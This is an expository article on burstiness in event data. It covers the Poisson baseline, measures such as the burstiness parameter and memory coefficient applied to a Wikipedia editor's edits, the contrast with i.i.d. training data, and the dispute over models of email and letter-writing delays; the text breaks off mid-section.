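# Burstiness in Naturalistic Data and How It Differs from Independently Sampled Training Data

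## What clustering in time means and what independent sampling assumes

Burstiness is the tendency of an item to occur in clusters separated by long gaps, more than chance would produce. The item can be a word in a book, an email from a colleague or an earthquake on a fault line. Physicists, linguists and computer scientists study burstiness, mostly by measuring the gaps. It matters for machine learning because the standard way of training a model on labelled examples relies on drawing each example at random, independently of the ones before it, from a fixed collection. That collection often holds equally many examples of every category. Text, video and records of human activity rarely come in that form.

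### Events and gaps

Charles Darwin used the word "instinct" 67 times in *On the Origin of Species*, a book of slightly more than 150,000 words. If these occurrences were evenly spaced, the word would appear about once every 2,200 words. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports that more than 50 of them are in a single chapter, titled "Instinct". "However" occurs 82 times in the same book and is spread much more evenly, because writers need it to connect contrasting statements on any subject.

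People and objects show the same pattern. Someone answers nine emails before the first meeting and then sends none until evening. A suitcase is in view for a week or two around a holiday and then sits in a cupboard for five months. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) lists library loans, print jobs, phone calls and web browsing among the human activities with this pattern, and earthquakes, solar flares and the firing of neurons among the natural phenomena.

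To study any of these, a researcher records the times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ at which one item occurred. This list is an event sequence. The gap between two successive occurrences is an inter-event time, τᵢ = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁, so n events give n − 1 gaps. In a text, word position replaces clock time. *Beyond word frequency* (Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter, 2009) illustrates this with its own abstract, where "the" occurs at positions 22, 41, 44 and 50, giving inter-event times of 19, 3 and 6 words.

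Each event sequence covers only one item, such as the 67 occurrences of "instinct" in the book, so a single text contains thousands of interleaved sequences, some bursty and some hardly so. A bursty sequence has many short gaps and a few very long ones. Researchers usually summarize this pattern with a single number computed from the mean and standard deviation of the gaps.

### Chance produces clusters too

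Saying that events cluster more than chance would produce requires a baseline, usually the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. Past events don't change the probability of an event in the next second. For text, *Burstiness of Verbs and Derived Nouns* (Pierrehumbert, 2012) describes the equivalent as a bag of balls, each with a word on it, where common words have more balls than rare ones. Someone draws a ball, writes down the word, and puts the ball back before drawing again.

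Events in a Poisson process are unevenly spaced, though many people expect them to be even. The gaps follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that a gap exceeds x times the average is e⁻ˣ. About 63% of gaps are therefore shorter than average, nearly 10% are shorter than a tenth of the average, and about 5% are longer than three times the average. If a phone rings as a Poisson process, once an hour on average, roughly one gap in ten lasts less than six minutes and one in twenty lasts more than three hours. A listener would probably report busy spells and quiet ones.

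The baseline also predicts counts. If a window of time or space contains λ events on average, the probability that it contains exactly k is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (Clarke, 1946) used this formula to check a wartime belief that the German flying bombs hitting London fell in clusters. Clarke divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the bombs in each. The total was 537, an average of 0.93 per square.

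| Bombs in a square | Squares counted | Squares expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 | 226.7 |
| 1 | 211 | 211.4 |
| 2 | 93 | 98.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 1.6 |

Real clustering would have left more squares with no bombs, more with many, and fewer in between than chance would produce. The counts don't show this pattern. Chance alone would give a fit at least this bad 88% of the time. Clarke had deliberately chosen an area where the average density of hits hardly varied. If one half of the map had been more likely to be hit than the other, the counts could have failed the same test even if the bombs fell independently.

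In *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, Feller reprints Clarke's table and remarks that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster". His best-known example of events in time is radioactive decay, in which a counter registered an average of 3.87 alpha particles per interval over 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds. It registered no particles in 57 intervals and seven particles in 139, where the Poisson formula predicts 54.4 and 140.3 intervals.

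Music listeners make the same mistake as wartime Londoners. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) describes complaints that the service's shuffle could not be random because it sometimes played the same artist two or three times in quick succession. The shuffle was random, since it made every order of the playlist equally likely, but the engineers changed it anyway. If an artist had four songs, the new method spaced them roughly 20% to 30% of the playlist's length apart. The company later went back to a plain random order and received similar complaints. Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) attributes these to listeners expecting an even spread, which randomness does not guarantee.

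A playlist that spaces out songs by the same artist is *more* regular than chance. Goh and Barabási (2008) found the same of heartbeats in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*. Bursty events are less regular than the Poisson baseline, and a run of two or three is not enough to establish burstiness.

### Three properties in one phrase

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) contrasted natural data, in which words, people and objects appear in clusters, with the "uniform, i.i.d. training distributions" of standard supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. They did so to help explain how language models come to learn from examples in their input.

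The abbreviation i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed". *Independent* means that knowing one example gives no information about any other. *Identically distributed* means every draw comes from the same distribution, so a picture of a cat is as likely on the ten-thousandth draw as on the first. The distribution does not have to be *uniform*, which would make all classes equally common. Repeated throws of a loaded die are i.i.d. even if half come up six.

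Each property can fail while the others hold. Hourly weather readings within one season have a roughly stable distribution, but a warm hour usually follows a warm hour. *Locally Linear Continual Learning for Time Series based on VC-Theoretical Generalization Bounds* (2026) treats this as a case where the distribution is stable but independence fails, so a thousand readings carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Throws of ten differently loaded dice, by contrast, are independent but not identically distributed. A model's own predictions can also change the distribution. In an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a program predicts congestion on a network link, the operator reroutes traffic in response, and the past data no longer describe the link. The textbook distinguishes this failure from dependence within the training data,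 although either one undermines the usual statistical guarantees.

Burstiness can arise when either assumption in "i.i.d." fails, independence or identical distribution. A shop's phone rings often during opening hours and almost never at night. The calls may be independent given the hour, in which case they cluster only because the rate changes. Emails can cluster because each one makes a reply more likely, so the events are not independent. *Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025) points out that a changing rate and memory between events both produce a wide spread of gaps and a positive burstiness score. The score alone therefore does not identify the cause.

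### The same thousand images in two orders

If a learner sees 1,000 images one at a time, 10 from each of 100 object classes, there are 999 transitions between consecutive images.

A list of 1,000 images, ten from each of 100 classes, has 999 steps from one image to the next. If the images are ordered by class, nine steps per class stay within that class, which makes 900 of the 999, or 90%. If the list is shuffled, the image after any given one is equally likely to be any of the other 999, nine of which share its class. The chance that a step stays within a class is then 9/999, or about 0.9%, and on average only nine steps in the whole list do. Independent sampling, which puts each image back before the next draw, would make the chance exactly 1%, so shuffling is very slightly less repetitive. The ordered and shuffled lists have the same images and class frequencies and differ only in order.

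The order of the classes determines which part of "i.i.d." a class-by-class list violates. If the classes are always in alphabetical order, the first ten images always come from the alphabetically first class, and later images come from other classes, so the draws are not identically distributed. If the classes are instead shuffled and each is shown as a block, every position is equally likely to hold an image from any of the 100 classes. The draws are then identically distributed but not independent, because anyone who has seen image 436 knows the class of image 437.

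Li, Mueller and Yao (2025) turn this sort of comparison into a formal test in *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis*. They average a similarity score over pairs of items that are close together in a list, widen the window step by step, and check whether the average behaves as expected if position made no difference. The test is sensitive to both dependence and a drifting distribution, and the user doesn't have to specify in advance which to look for.

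In a single pass through the class-by-class list, the gaps between occurrences don't show the clustering. Each class has nine gaps, all equal to 1, which looks perfectly regular because the long stretches without the class come before its first image and after its last, so they aren't counted as gaps. The same problem arises with a word confined to one part of a book, and *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* credits Zhou and Slater with the remedy of also counting the distances to the beginning and end of the text. If the learner goes through the list repeatedly, as neural networks usually do with their training data, the gaps do show the clustering, because each class then has nine gaps of 1 followed by a gap of 991, over and over.

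### Order and overall frequency

The marginal distribution of a dataset describes how common each item is overall, ignoring order. In the example it is uniform, at 1% per class. In natural data it is often Zipfian, meaning a few items are very common and most are rare. In the textbook form, the second most common item occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on.

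A Zipfian distribution and burstiness often turn up in the same data, but neither implies the other, and all four combinations exist.

| | Random order | Clustered order |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal frequencies** | 1,000 images, 10 per class, shuffled | The same images, class by class |
| **Zipfian frequencies** | The words of a novel, shuffled | The novel as written |

Shuffling the words of a novel removes their burstiness but doesn't change how often each word occurs, so the Zipfian distribution stays the same.

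However, skewed frequencies can look like clustering. If the 100 classes follow a standard Zipfian distribution, the largest has about 193 of the 1,000 images and the smallest about 2. When the images are shown class by class, 900 of the 999 steps from one image to the next still stay within a class, because there are only 99 changes of class. After shuffling, about 6% of steps stay within a class, over six times the share in the balanced set, because images from the large classes come up often. A fair measure of burstiness therefore compares the gaps between an item's occurrences with the gaps expected from that item's own frequency.

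With that correction, frequency is a poor guide to burstiness. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* reports an index that Ortuño and colleagues computed for words in an English Bible, on which a word scattered at random scores 1. "Saul" occurs 420 times and "Absalom" only 108, yet they score 9.17 and 9.12. Altmann and colleagues likewise conclude that the pattern in which words recur cannot be predicted from Zipf's law. In the online discussions that Pierrehumbert reviews, however, frequent words tend to be somewhat more evenly spread, though a word's type of meaning predicts its burstiness better.

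### What is drawn at random

Whether a dataset counts as i.i.d. also depends on the sampling unit, the item the program draws at random. It may be a single image, a sequence or a whole document.

Suppose a program picks 1,000 articles at random from a news archive, each 500 words long. The articles are drawn independently, but the words within each article are not. An article about a volcano will probably contain "volcano" several times, while most of the others won't contain it at all. Pierrehumbert notes that once a word characterises the topic of a document, a second occurrence there is far more likely than the word's average frequency would predict. The sample therefore holds 1,000 independent articles but far fewer than 500,000 independent words. Randomising the order of the articles does not change this, because the clusters are within each article.

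*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* also describes an experiment by Montemurro and Pury, which shows that the effect of shuffling a text depends on the unit shuffled. They joined 36 of Shakespeare's plays into one text and computed its Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a sequence without long-range correlations and higher when distant parts are related. The exponent was 0.69 for the plays as written, 0.57 after they shuffled whole sentences but kept the words inside each in order, and 0.52 after they shuffled individual words.

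Sometimes the unit sampled is a person. Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many people's phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes the common scheme, in which a server picks a random set of phones each round and each phone computes an update from its own data. Even if the phones are drawn fairly at random, all the data on any one phone reflect its owner's habits. The draw is also uneven over time, because phones usually take part at night, when they are charging and idle, and night comes at different hours in different places. The paper classifies this unevenness as a violation of independence, but it could equally be called a changing distribution, and the field does not use the terms consistently.

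## One Wikipedia editor's edits and the measures of burstiness

Over eight and a half years ending in 2015, one person edited the English Wikipedia more than 1.1 million times, or about 350 times a day. *Burst-tree decomposition of time series reveals the structure of temporal correlations* (Jo, Hiraoka and Kivelä, 2020) takes the times of these edits, to the second, from a public copy of the site's history. Karsai and Jo use the same sequence to illustrate five standard measures of burstiness. For this editor, the measures seem to give conflicting results on whether the gaps between edits are related.

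The average gap between edits was about four minutes. If the edits had followed a Poisson process at that rate, the entire record would contain, on average, 0.4 gaps of more than an hour. The actual record presumably has a gap that long on most nights, when the editor was asleep.

### The lengths of the gaps

The inter-event time distribution, P(τ), describes how common gaps of each length τ are. The editor's gaps follow a power law,

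P(τ) ∝ τ^(−α), with α = 1.77,

between 30 seconds and 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Doubling the length of a gap makes it 2^1.77, or about 3.4, times rarer. This is true of the step from one minute to two and also of the step from one hour to two. In a Poisson process with the same average, two-hour gaps would be over two million times rarer than one-hour gaps. Statisticians call a distribution like the editor's heavy-tailed, because very long gaps remain fairly common.

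The burstiness parameter B reduces this distribution to one number. If μ is the mean gap and σ the standard deviation of the gaps,

B = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ).

When all gaps are equal, σ is 0 and B is −1. In a Poisson process, σ equals μ, so B is 0. B approaches 1 as σ grows much larger than μ. The editor's B is about 0.914 because the standard deviation, about an hour and a half, is about 22 times the mean of about four minutes. Changing the unit from seconds to minutes divides both μ and σ by 60 and leaves B unchanged, so B can be used to compare systems that run at very different speeds.

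As an example of the calculation, suppose twelve events occur at times 1 to 4, 41 to 44 and 81 to 84. The eleven gaps between them are 1, 1, 1, 37, 1, 1, 1, 37, 1, 1 and 1. The gaps add up to 83, so the mean is 83/11 = 7.55. Their squares add up to 9 × 1 + 2 × 1,369 = 2,747, an average of 249.7. Subtracting the square of the mean, 56.9, leaves a variance of 192.8 and a standard deviation of 13.9. B is therefore (13.9 − 7.55)/(13.9 + 7.55), or about 0.30.

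### Why few events cap B

A value of 0.30 looks modest for three tight clusters with long silences between them. But eleven gaps could not have produced a B much above 0.5. Suppose N gaps add up to a total time T. Their standard deviation is largest when all but one of them shrink to nothing and the remaining gap takes up the whole of T. The mean is then T/N and the average square is T²/N, so the variance is T²/N − T²/N², and the ratio σ/μ is √(N − 1). The highest possible B is

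(√(N − 1) − 1)/(√(N − 1) + 1),

which is 0.52 for eleven gaps. Reaching 0.9 takes at least 362 gaps, however bursty the source.

Kim and Jo (2016), in *Burstiness parameter for finite event sequences*, found this ceiling in 698 million tweets from about 5.5 million accounts in the United States. Among accounts with few tweets, B has an upper limit that rises with the number of tweets. A difference in B between a quiet account and a busy one therefore partly reflects how much each account posts.

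Their correction uses the ratio r = σ/μ. In terms of r, the original parameter is B = (r − 1)/(r + 1). Kim and Jo look for a score of the same general form, Bₙ = (ar − b)/(r + c), and choose the constants so that three reference cases come out right for n events:

- Equal gaps, with r = 0, score −1. This requires b = c.
- Events scattered at random score 0. With few events, r in this case is slightly below 1, at √((n − 1)/(n + 1)).
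- The most extreme clustering, with r = √(n − 1), scores 1.

Solving for a, b and c gives

Bₙ = (√(n + 1)·r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2)·r + √(n − 1)).

In the twelve-event example, r is 1.84, and the correction for n = 12 raises the score from 0.30 to about 0.53. For the Wikipedia editor, the correction only raises the score from 0.914 to 0.916.

Later users differ on what n counts. Kim and Jo define n as the number of events, but their derivation treats time as a circle, with an extra gap from the last event back to the first, so the number of gaps equals the number of events. An ordinary record has a start and an end, so it has one fewer gap than events. An appendix to their paper covers such a record by counting the stretches before the first event and after the last as gaps, and leaves the usual practice of discarding them to future work. *Finding Structure in Time*, a tutorial for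 developmental psychologists, describes the correction as depending on the number of intervals, which would make n = 11 in the example and the score 0.55.

The tutorial's reading fits the algebra better for a record with two ends, because the maximum score and the score for a random sequence both depend on the number of gaps used to calculate σ and μ. Setting n = 12 for eleven gaps would limit the score to 0.96 rather than 1. The choice makes little difference in long sequences. The tutorial also says the corrected and uncorrected formulas converge at about 100 intervals, but this is roughly right only for mild burstiness. With 100 intervals and r = 5, B is 0.67 and the corrected score is 0.80. To decide whether a short record is bursty, the tutorial recommends simulating many Poisson sequences of similar size and checking whether the observed B falls outside their range.

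### The order of the gaps

Shuffling the gaps changes neither μ nor σ, so B does not depend on their order. Goh and Barabási demonstrated this by rearranging the gaps in a simulated Poisson sequence so that short gaps followed short ones and long gaps followed long ones. The events then formed conspicuous clusters, but B stayed the same.

The memory coefficient M measures this kind of arrangement. It is the ordinary correlation between each gap and the next. For m gaps,

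M = (1/(m − 1)) Σ (τᵢ − μ₁)(τᵢ₊₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁σ₂),

where the sum runs over the m − 1 pairs of neighbouring gaps. The mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ cover all gaps except the last, and μ₂ and σ₂ all except the first. Goh and Barabási's rearrangement raised M from 0.02 to 0.90. Alternating short and long gaps instead brought it down to −0.74.

The editor's M is about 0.017. Random shuffles of the 1.1 million gaps would typically give values within about 0.001 of zero, so the correlation is real but tiny. The length of one gap accounts for about 0.03% of the variance in the next.

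Burst sizes can depend on more than two gaps at a time. The analyst chooses a time window Δt and defines a burst as a run of events in which no gap exceeds Δt. The burst size, b, is the number of events in the run. With a window of 10, the twelve-event example has three bursts of size 4, and with a window of 40 it has a single burst of size 12.

Karsai, Kaski and colleagues (2011), in *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour*, introduced this measure because it can separate a relation between gaps from a wide spread of gap lengths. Suppose the gaps are unrelated and a fraction p of them fit within the window. A burst of exactly b events needs b − 1 short gaps in a row and then a long one, which has probability

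Q(b) = p^(b − 1)(1 − p).

Every additional event multiplies the probability by p, so large bursts become exponentially rare whatever the distribution of the gaps.

The editor's burst sizes instead follow a power law, Q(b) ∝ b^(−β) with β = 2.52, for windows from five minutes to three hours. With a window for which the average burst has 50 events, unrelated gaps would make bursts of at least 1,000 events almost 80 million times rarer than bursts of at least 100, but under the power law they are about 33 times rarer.

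Karsai and colleagues also describe burst sizes by the chance that a burst of n events continues. If the gaps between events are unrelated, this chance is p whatever the value of n. For a power law it is (n/(n + 1))^(β − 1), which rises with n. With the editor's exponent, the chance is 87% after 10 edits and 98.5% after 100.

The fifth measure, the autocorrelation function, ignores gaps and bursts and compares the record with a delayed copy of itself. Let x(t) be 1 in any second that contains an edit and 0 in every other second. For a delay t_d,

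A(t_d) = (⟨x(t)x(t + t_d)⟩ − ⟨x(t)⟩²)/(⟨x(t)²⟩ − ⟨x(t)⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for an average over time. Yu and Jo (2025), in *Analysis of the autocorrelation function for time series with higher-order temporal correlations*, simplify this to (Z − λ)/(1 − λ). Here λ is the share of seconds that contain an event, and Z is the probability of finding an event exactly t_d after another one. In the twelve-event example every event in the first two clusters has another event 40 steps later, so the function is high at a delay of 40. At a delay of 20 no event has a partner, and the function is negative.

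A Poisson process has an autocorrelation of zero at every delay above zero. The autocorrelation of the editor's edits falls very slowly with the delay t_d, as t_d^(−γ) with γ = 0.20, so a delay ten times longer lowers it by only 37%.

### Whether the editor's gaps are related

| Measure | Wikipedia editor | Poisson process | Does the order of the gaps matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-event time distribution | Power law, α = 1.77 | Exponential | No |
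| Burstiness parameter B | 0.914 | 0 | No |
| Memory coefficient M | 0.017 | 0 | Yes |
| Burst sizes | Power law, β = 2.52 | Exponential decline | Yes |
| Autocorrelation function | Power law, γ = 0.20 | 0 at every delay | Yes |

An M this close to zero suggests that the gaps are unrelated, and the autocorrelation function seems to confirm this. *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks* (Jo and Hiraoka, 2019) gives the rule that α + γ = 2 when unrelated gaps follow a power law with α between 1 and 2.

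The rule follows from how events accumulate. With such an α, the longest of N gaps grows roughly as N^(1/(α − 1)) and makes up much of the total time, so the number of events in a stretch of length t grows as t^(α − 1). The chance of finding an event at a delay t is the rate at which this number increases, which is proportional to t^(α − 2), so γ = 2 − α. For the editor, this predicts a γ of 0.23, close to the measured 0.20.

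But gaps between edits that are unrelated to each other cannot produce a power law of burst sizes. When Jo and colleagues shuffled the editor's gaps 100 times and measured the bursts again, the heavy tail of burst sizes disappeared. In the original record, large bursts also tended to come next to other large bursts. The sizes of successive bursts had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 across a wide range of time windows, and shuffling removed this correlation as well.

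The autocorrelation function is poor evidence on this question, because a wide spread of gaps is enough to make it decline slowly. It still declined slowly after Karsai and colleagues shuffled the gaps in records of phone calls, text messages and emails. A sum near 2 doesn't establish that gaps are unrelated either. Yu and Jo cite an earlier result that the rule still holds when each gap depends on the one before it.

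In simulations with a burst-size exponent below 3, like the editor's, Jo and Hiraoka found that γ was larger than the rule predicts, whereas the editor's γ is slightly smaller. But the simulations formed bigger bursts by always joining the largest with the largest, and Jo and Hiraoka acknowledge that real bursts don't merge so neatly. In Yu and Jo's model, which uses exponential distributions for simplicity, a positive correlation between successive burst sizes raises the autocorrelation curve. The curve thus depends on how the bursts are arranged as well as on the gaps, and different arrangements may leave the sum close to 2.

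Not every human record contains such bursts. Karsai and colleagues found that burst sizes in mobile phone calls followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.1, which persisted when they grouped callers by activity level and when they removed the daily rhythm. Jo and Hiraoka mention another study that found exponentially distributed burst sizes in individual users' calls.

### What the memory coefficient misses

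M already fails in the twelve-event example. Its value there is −0.25, which would normally indicate that short and long gaps tend to alternate. Each long gap does have short gaps on both sides, and those four pairs outweigh the six pairs in which both gaps are short. But the pattern repeats every four gaps, and M cannot detect this because it compares only neighbouring gaps.

Jo and Hiraoka (2018), in *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts*, worked out how M depends on burst sizes. They divide the gaps into short ones, which fit within the window, and long ones, which don't. Every pair of neighbouring gaps then corresponds to something about the bursts:

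- Two long gaps in a row enclose a burst of size 1.
- A long gap followed by a short one marks the start of a larger burst, and a short gap followed by a long one marks its end.
- A burst of size b contains b − 2 pairs of short gaps, if b is at least 2.

They assume that two neighbouring gaps have no further relation once it is known whether each is short or long. Counting the pairs then leads to

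M ≈ (⟨b⟩Q(1) − 1)(μ − μ_short)²/σ²,

where ⟨b⟩ is the average burst size, Q(1) the share of bursts that consist of a single event, and μ_short the average short gap. The average burst size is 1 divided by the share of long gaps, so it is the same for any order of the gaps. Of everything in the burst-size distribution that depends on order, only Q(1) affects M. Two records with the same gaps and the same share of isolated events have the same M under this formula, even if one has bursts of several thousand events and the other has none above fifty.

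The last factor in the formula shrinks M further when data are very bursty. It cannot exceed μ²/σ², and the editor's σ is 22 times μ, so the factor is at most about 0.002. If the formula held exactly for the editor, an M of 0.017 would mean that isolated edits were at least nine times as common as they would be if the gaps were unrelated, which is a strong pattern despite the small M.

Earthquakes in Japan have almost the same burst-size exponent as the editor's edits, about 2.5, but their M is about 0.2, more than ten times as high. Jo and Hiraoka calculated M for power-law gaps with an upper cutoff. For burst-size exponents around 4, as in phone calls, M was near zero whatever the exponent of the gaps. With two windows instead of one, M could be negative. Jo and Hiraoka suggest also correlating gaps that are k places apart. In the twelve-event example, this correlation is exactly 1 for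 k = 4.

Another method, from Jo and colleagues, uses every window at once, so it doesn't depend on neighbouring gaps or on one chosen window. It starts with a window so short that every event is its own burst, then widens it gradually. Each time the window reaches the length of a gap, the bursts on either side of that gap merge, until one burst contains everything. The mergers form a tree, which together with the list of gap lengths is enough to reconstruct the original sequence exactly. The tree can also be combined with a different list of gap lengths, which separates the lengths of the gaps from their arrangement.

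Birhanu and Jo (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of burst-merging kernels for bursty time series*, estimated which bursts tend to merge by comparing the number of merges for each pair of burst sizes with the number expected if bursts were paired at random. They applied this method to the Wikipedia editor, a Twitter account with about 87,000 tweets, 110,000 heartbeats of a healthy person and 200,000 Japanese earthquakes. In all four records, large bursts merged more readily than small ones, and bursts merged more readily with others of similar size. So a long run of the editor's edits tends to have another run close by, often also a long one.

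Both tendencies appear to be necessary for the pattern in the editor's data. Jo and colleagues simulated sequences with each tendency alone. When bursts tended to pair with others of similar size but large bursts had no general advantage, successive burst sizes were correlated, but very large bursts were rarer. With only the advantage for large bursts, very large bursts were again rarer and the correlation nearly vanished. These rules describe how the gaps are arranged but do not explain why. The causes proposed for human bursts come mostly from research on letters and emails.

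### Human activity, earthquakes, heartbeats and letters of the alphabet

Goh and Barabási used B and M as the two axes of a map on which they placed very different systems.

| Events | B | M |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, phone calls, library loans, print jobs | High | Small or negligible |
| Earthquakes in Japan, daily precipitation in New Mexico | Positive | Positive, similar to B |
| Heartbeats of healthy people | −0.69 | About 0.97 |
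| Letters of the alphabet in two novels | About 0 | About 0.01 |

In patients with congestive heart failure, heartbeats are even more regular than in healthy people, with a B of about −0.8. The high M means that each interval is close in length to the one before.

For the novels, *David Copperfield* and a Hungarian work by Géza Gárdonyi, each occurrence of a given letter is an event, and the gaps are counted in letters. Like Darwin's "however", the letter "e" appears whatever the subject, so it occurs at close to random intervals. By contrast, the Weibull distribution describes the gaps between occurrences of the same word better than the exponential does.

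Human activities have a high B and an M near zero, which establishes only that neighbouring gaps in activity are bursty on the whole and weakly correlated with each other. Goh and Barabási concluded from where these activities fall on the map that memory plays only a small part in their burstiness, which they found surprising. The Wikipedia editor falls in the same region, and the editor's burst sizes show that the conclusion does not follow.

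B has a similar limitation. As Goh and Barabási point out, a value of zero does not prove that events follow a Poisson process. B is zero whenever the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, which can also happen with other distributions, such as the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the gaps follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of those logarithms is about 0.83, B is zero, yet fewer than 1% of the gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with nearly 10% in a Poisson process. B therefore cannot distinguish a phone that hardly ever rings twice in quick succession from one that rings at random.

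## Letters and emails and why people act in clusters

In October 1921 Albert Einstein replied to a letter the physicist Ralph Kronig had sent thirteen months earlier. He said he had come across it while "eating myself through a mountain of correspondence". In *Human Dynamics*, Oliveira and Barabási (2005) treat such delays as part of a regular pattern. More than half of Einstein's replies, and 63% of Charles Darwin's, took less than ten days, but a few took years.

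The first data of this kind came from email. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) used a log of about 129,000 messages from 3,188 accounts at a European university over 83 days. The log gives each message's sender, recipient, size and time to the second, but not its text. Barabási measured the gaps between one person's successive emails, and the time between receiving a message from someone and next writing to that person. For the user he plotted, both followed a power law with an exponent near 1. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues, 2006) fitted the gaps of many users and found exponents scattered around 1.

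The records cover 7,591 letters from Darwin and more than 14,500 from Einstein, and Vázquez and colleagues added Sigmund Freud's. For all three men, the waiting times before replies had an exponent of about 3/2. The gaps between successive letters were also heavy-tailed, but the men's rates of writing changed greatly over their lives.

Waits of ten to a hundred hours are as common as waits of one to ten hours if the exponent is 1, but only about a third as common if it is 3/2. The same ratios apply to each further tenfold range.

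### The priority list

Barabási explains this clustering with a model of a to-do list that has a fixed number of tasks, L, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. At each step, the person does the highest-priority task with probability p and otherwise picks one at random. A new task with a random priority then replaces the completed one. If p is close to 0, waiting times are exponentially distributed. If p is close to 1, they follow a power law with exponent 1, even when the list has only two tasks.

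With two tasks and p = 1, the distribution of waiting times can be worked out by hand. The task left on the list is always the least urgent one so far. The nth task to arrive is the least urgent so far with probability 1/n, and the person does any other new task at once. A least urgent task stays until an even less urgent one arrives, which happens exactly w arrivals later with probability n/((n + w)(n + w − 1)). Multiplying the two probabilities and summing over all n shows that the expected number of tasks that wait w steps is 1/w, a power law with exponent 1.

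For letters, Oliveira and Barabási let the list grow. Letters arrive at a rate λ, and the person answers them at a rate μ, most important first. The waiting times then follow

P(w) ∝ w^(−3/2) e^(−w/w₀), with w₀ = 1/(μ(1 − √(λ/μ))²).

If someone can answer one letter a day, the cutoff w₀ is about 12 days when letters arrive at half that rate and about 380 days when they arrive at nine-tenths of it. The exponent is 3/2 because an unimportant letter has to wait until the pile of more important ones is empty. The pile grows and shrinks like a random walk, and the times a random walk takes to return to zero have this exponent. Darwin and Einstein replied to only 32% and 24% of their letters, so in the model their piles would grow without limit. In simulations of that case, the waiting times of the answered letters still have an exponent of 3/2.

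### The email dispute

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reanalysed the same log and rejected both the power law and the model. They pointed out that some of the plotted gaps were too short for anyone to have written an email. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez (2005), in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, answered that the server splits a message with many recipients into batches and logs them seconds apart. This explains the shortest gaps, which have little bearing on the long ones.

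The critics also found that a log-normal distribution fits the gaps far better than a power law, even if one starts 90% confident in the power law. Unlike a power law, a log-normal has a typical value, which was about 45 minutes for one user they examined. The reply concedes that a log-normal may fit some users equally well, but says that 83 days of data are too few to decide and objects that the critics offer no mechanism that would produce a log-normal.

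A more damaging objection is that when p is very close to 1, the person in the model does 99.9% of tasks immediately. In the two-task case above, only about 14 of the first million tasks are ever the least urgent so far, and the rest don't wait at all. Barabási and his co-authors argued that this peak of immediate responses is real. An email that arrives at 9:00 hasn't really waited three hours if its recipient first looks at 11:56 and answers instantly. So they measured each wait from the first email the recipient sent to anyone after the message arrived, and found a large peak of immediate replies.

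Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral replied in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (2006) that nobody knows when the recipient read the message, or whether the recipient's next email to its sender was an answer. They also noted that with Barabási's settings the model needs about ten million tasks to reach a steady state, which would take some 300 years at 100 emails a day.

Their most important point is that the model explains waiting times but not bursts. The person completes one task at every step, so the gaps between tasks are all equal. Barabási had suggested that emails compete on the list with shopping, phone calls and other activities, which would make the gaps between emails uneven. But if each new task has the same chance of being an email, and the person does nearly every task on arrival, the emails come almost at random. The priority list needs another mechanism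 to produce clusters.

### Daily cycles and sessions

Three years after the original paper, its critics proposed a mechanism in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009). They illustrate it with a fictitious student, Katie, who sends three emails before a morning class, one after lunch, four after finishing her homework, and none at the weekend. In their model, email sessions begin at random, at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week. After the first email in a session, the person sends some number of others at a constant, faster rate. The combination of nights, weekends and sessions produces a wide spread of gaps between emails, even if people don't rank anything by urgency.

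They fitted the model to 394 accounts from the same log. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the model for one account and a power law with exponent 1 for 344. The power law predicts too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, the time from one working day to the next. A correct model should fail the test for about 20 of 394 accounts by chance. A single failure suggests that the fitting procedure favored the model, perhaps because it chose which emails belonged to which session so as to match the distribution of gaps.

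In *On universality in human correspondence activity* (2009), Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues applied a similar model to the letters of 16 people, including Darwin, Einstein and Hemingway. They divided each person's life into stretches of about a year, each with its own rate of writing and its own probability of adding another letter after finishing one. The test rejected the model for 2 of Einstein's 54 stretches, and 2.7 rejections would be expected by chance if the model were correct. They concluded that different exponents for letters and emails need not mean different causes.

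The two sides were partly explaining different things. In *Hidden scaling patterns and universality in written communication* (2013), Formentin, Lovison and colleagues measured each waiting time by the number of messages the person sent before replying, instead of in days or seconds. Measured this way, waiting times for letters, emails and text messages all had average exponents near 3/2, and a model based on a priority list reproduced them closely. But the calculation uses the observed gaps between sent messages rather than predicting them. Priorities may therefore determine which message a person answers next, while something else determines when the person writes.

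### Burstiness after removing the cycles

If daily and weekly cycles caused all the clustering, removing them should leave something close to a Poisson process. Jo, Karsai and colleagues tried removing them in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), using 322 million calls by 5.2 million people over 119 days. They estimated how each person's rate of calling varied over the week, then stretched the periods when that person usually called often and compressed the periods when they usually called less, so that the average rate became constant.

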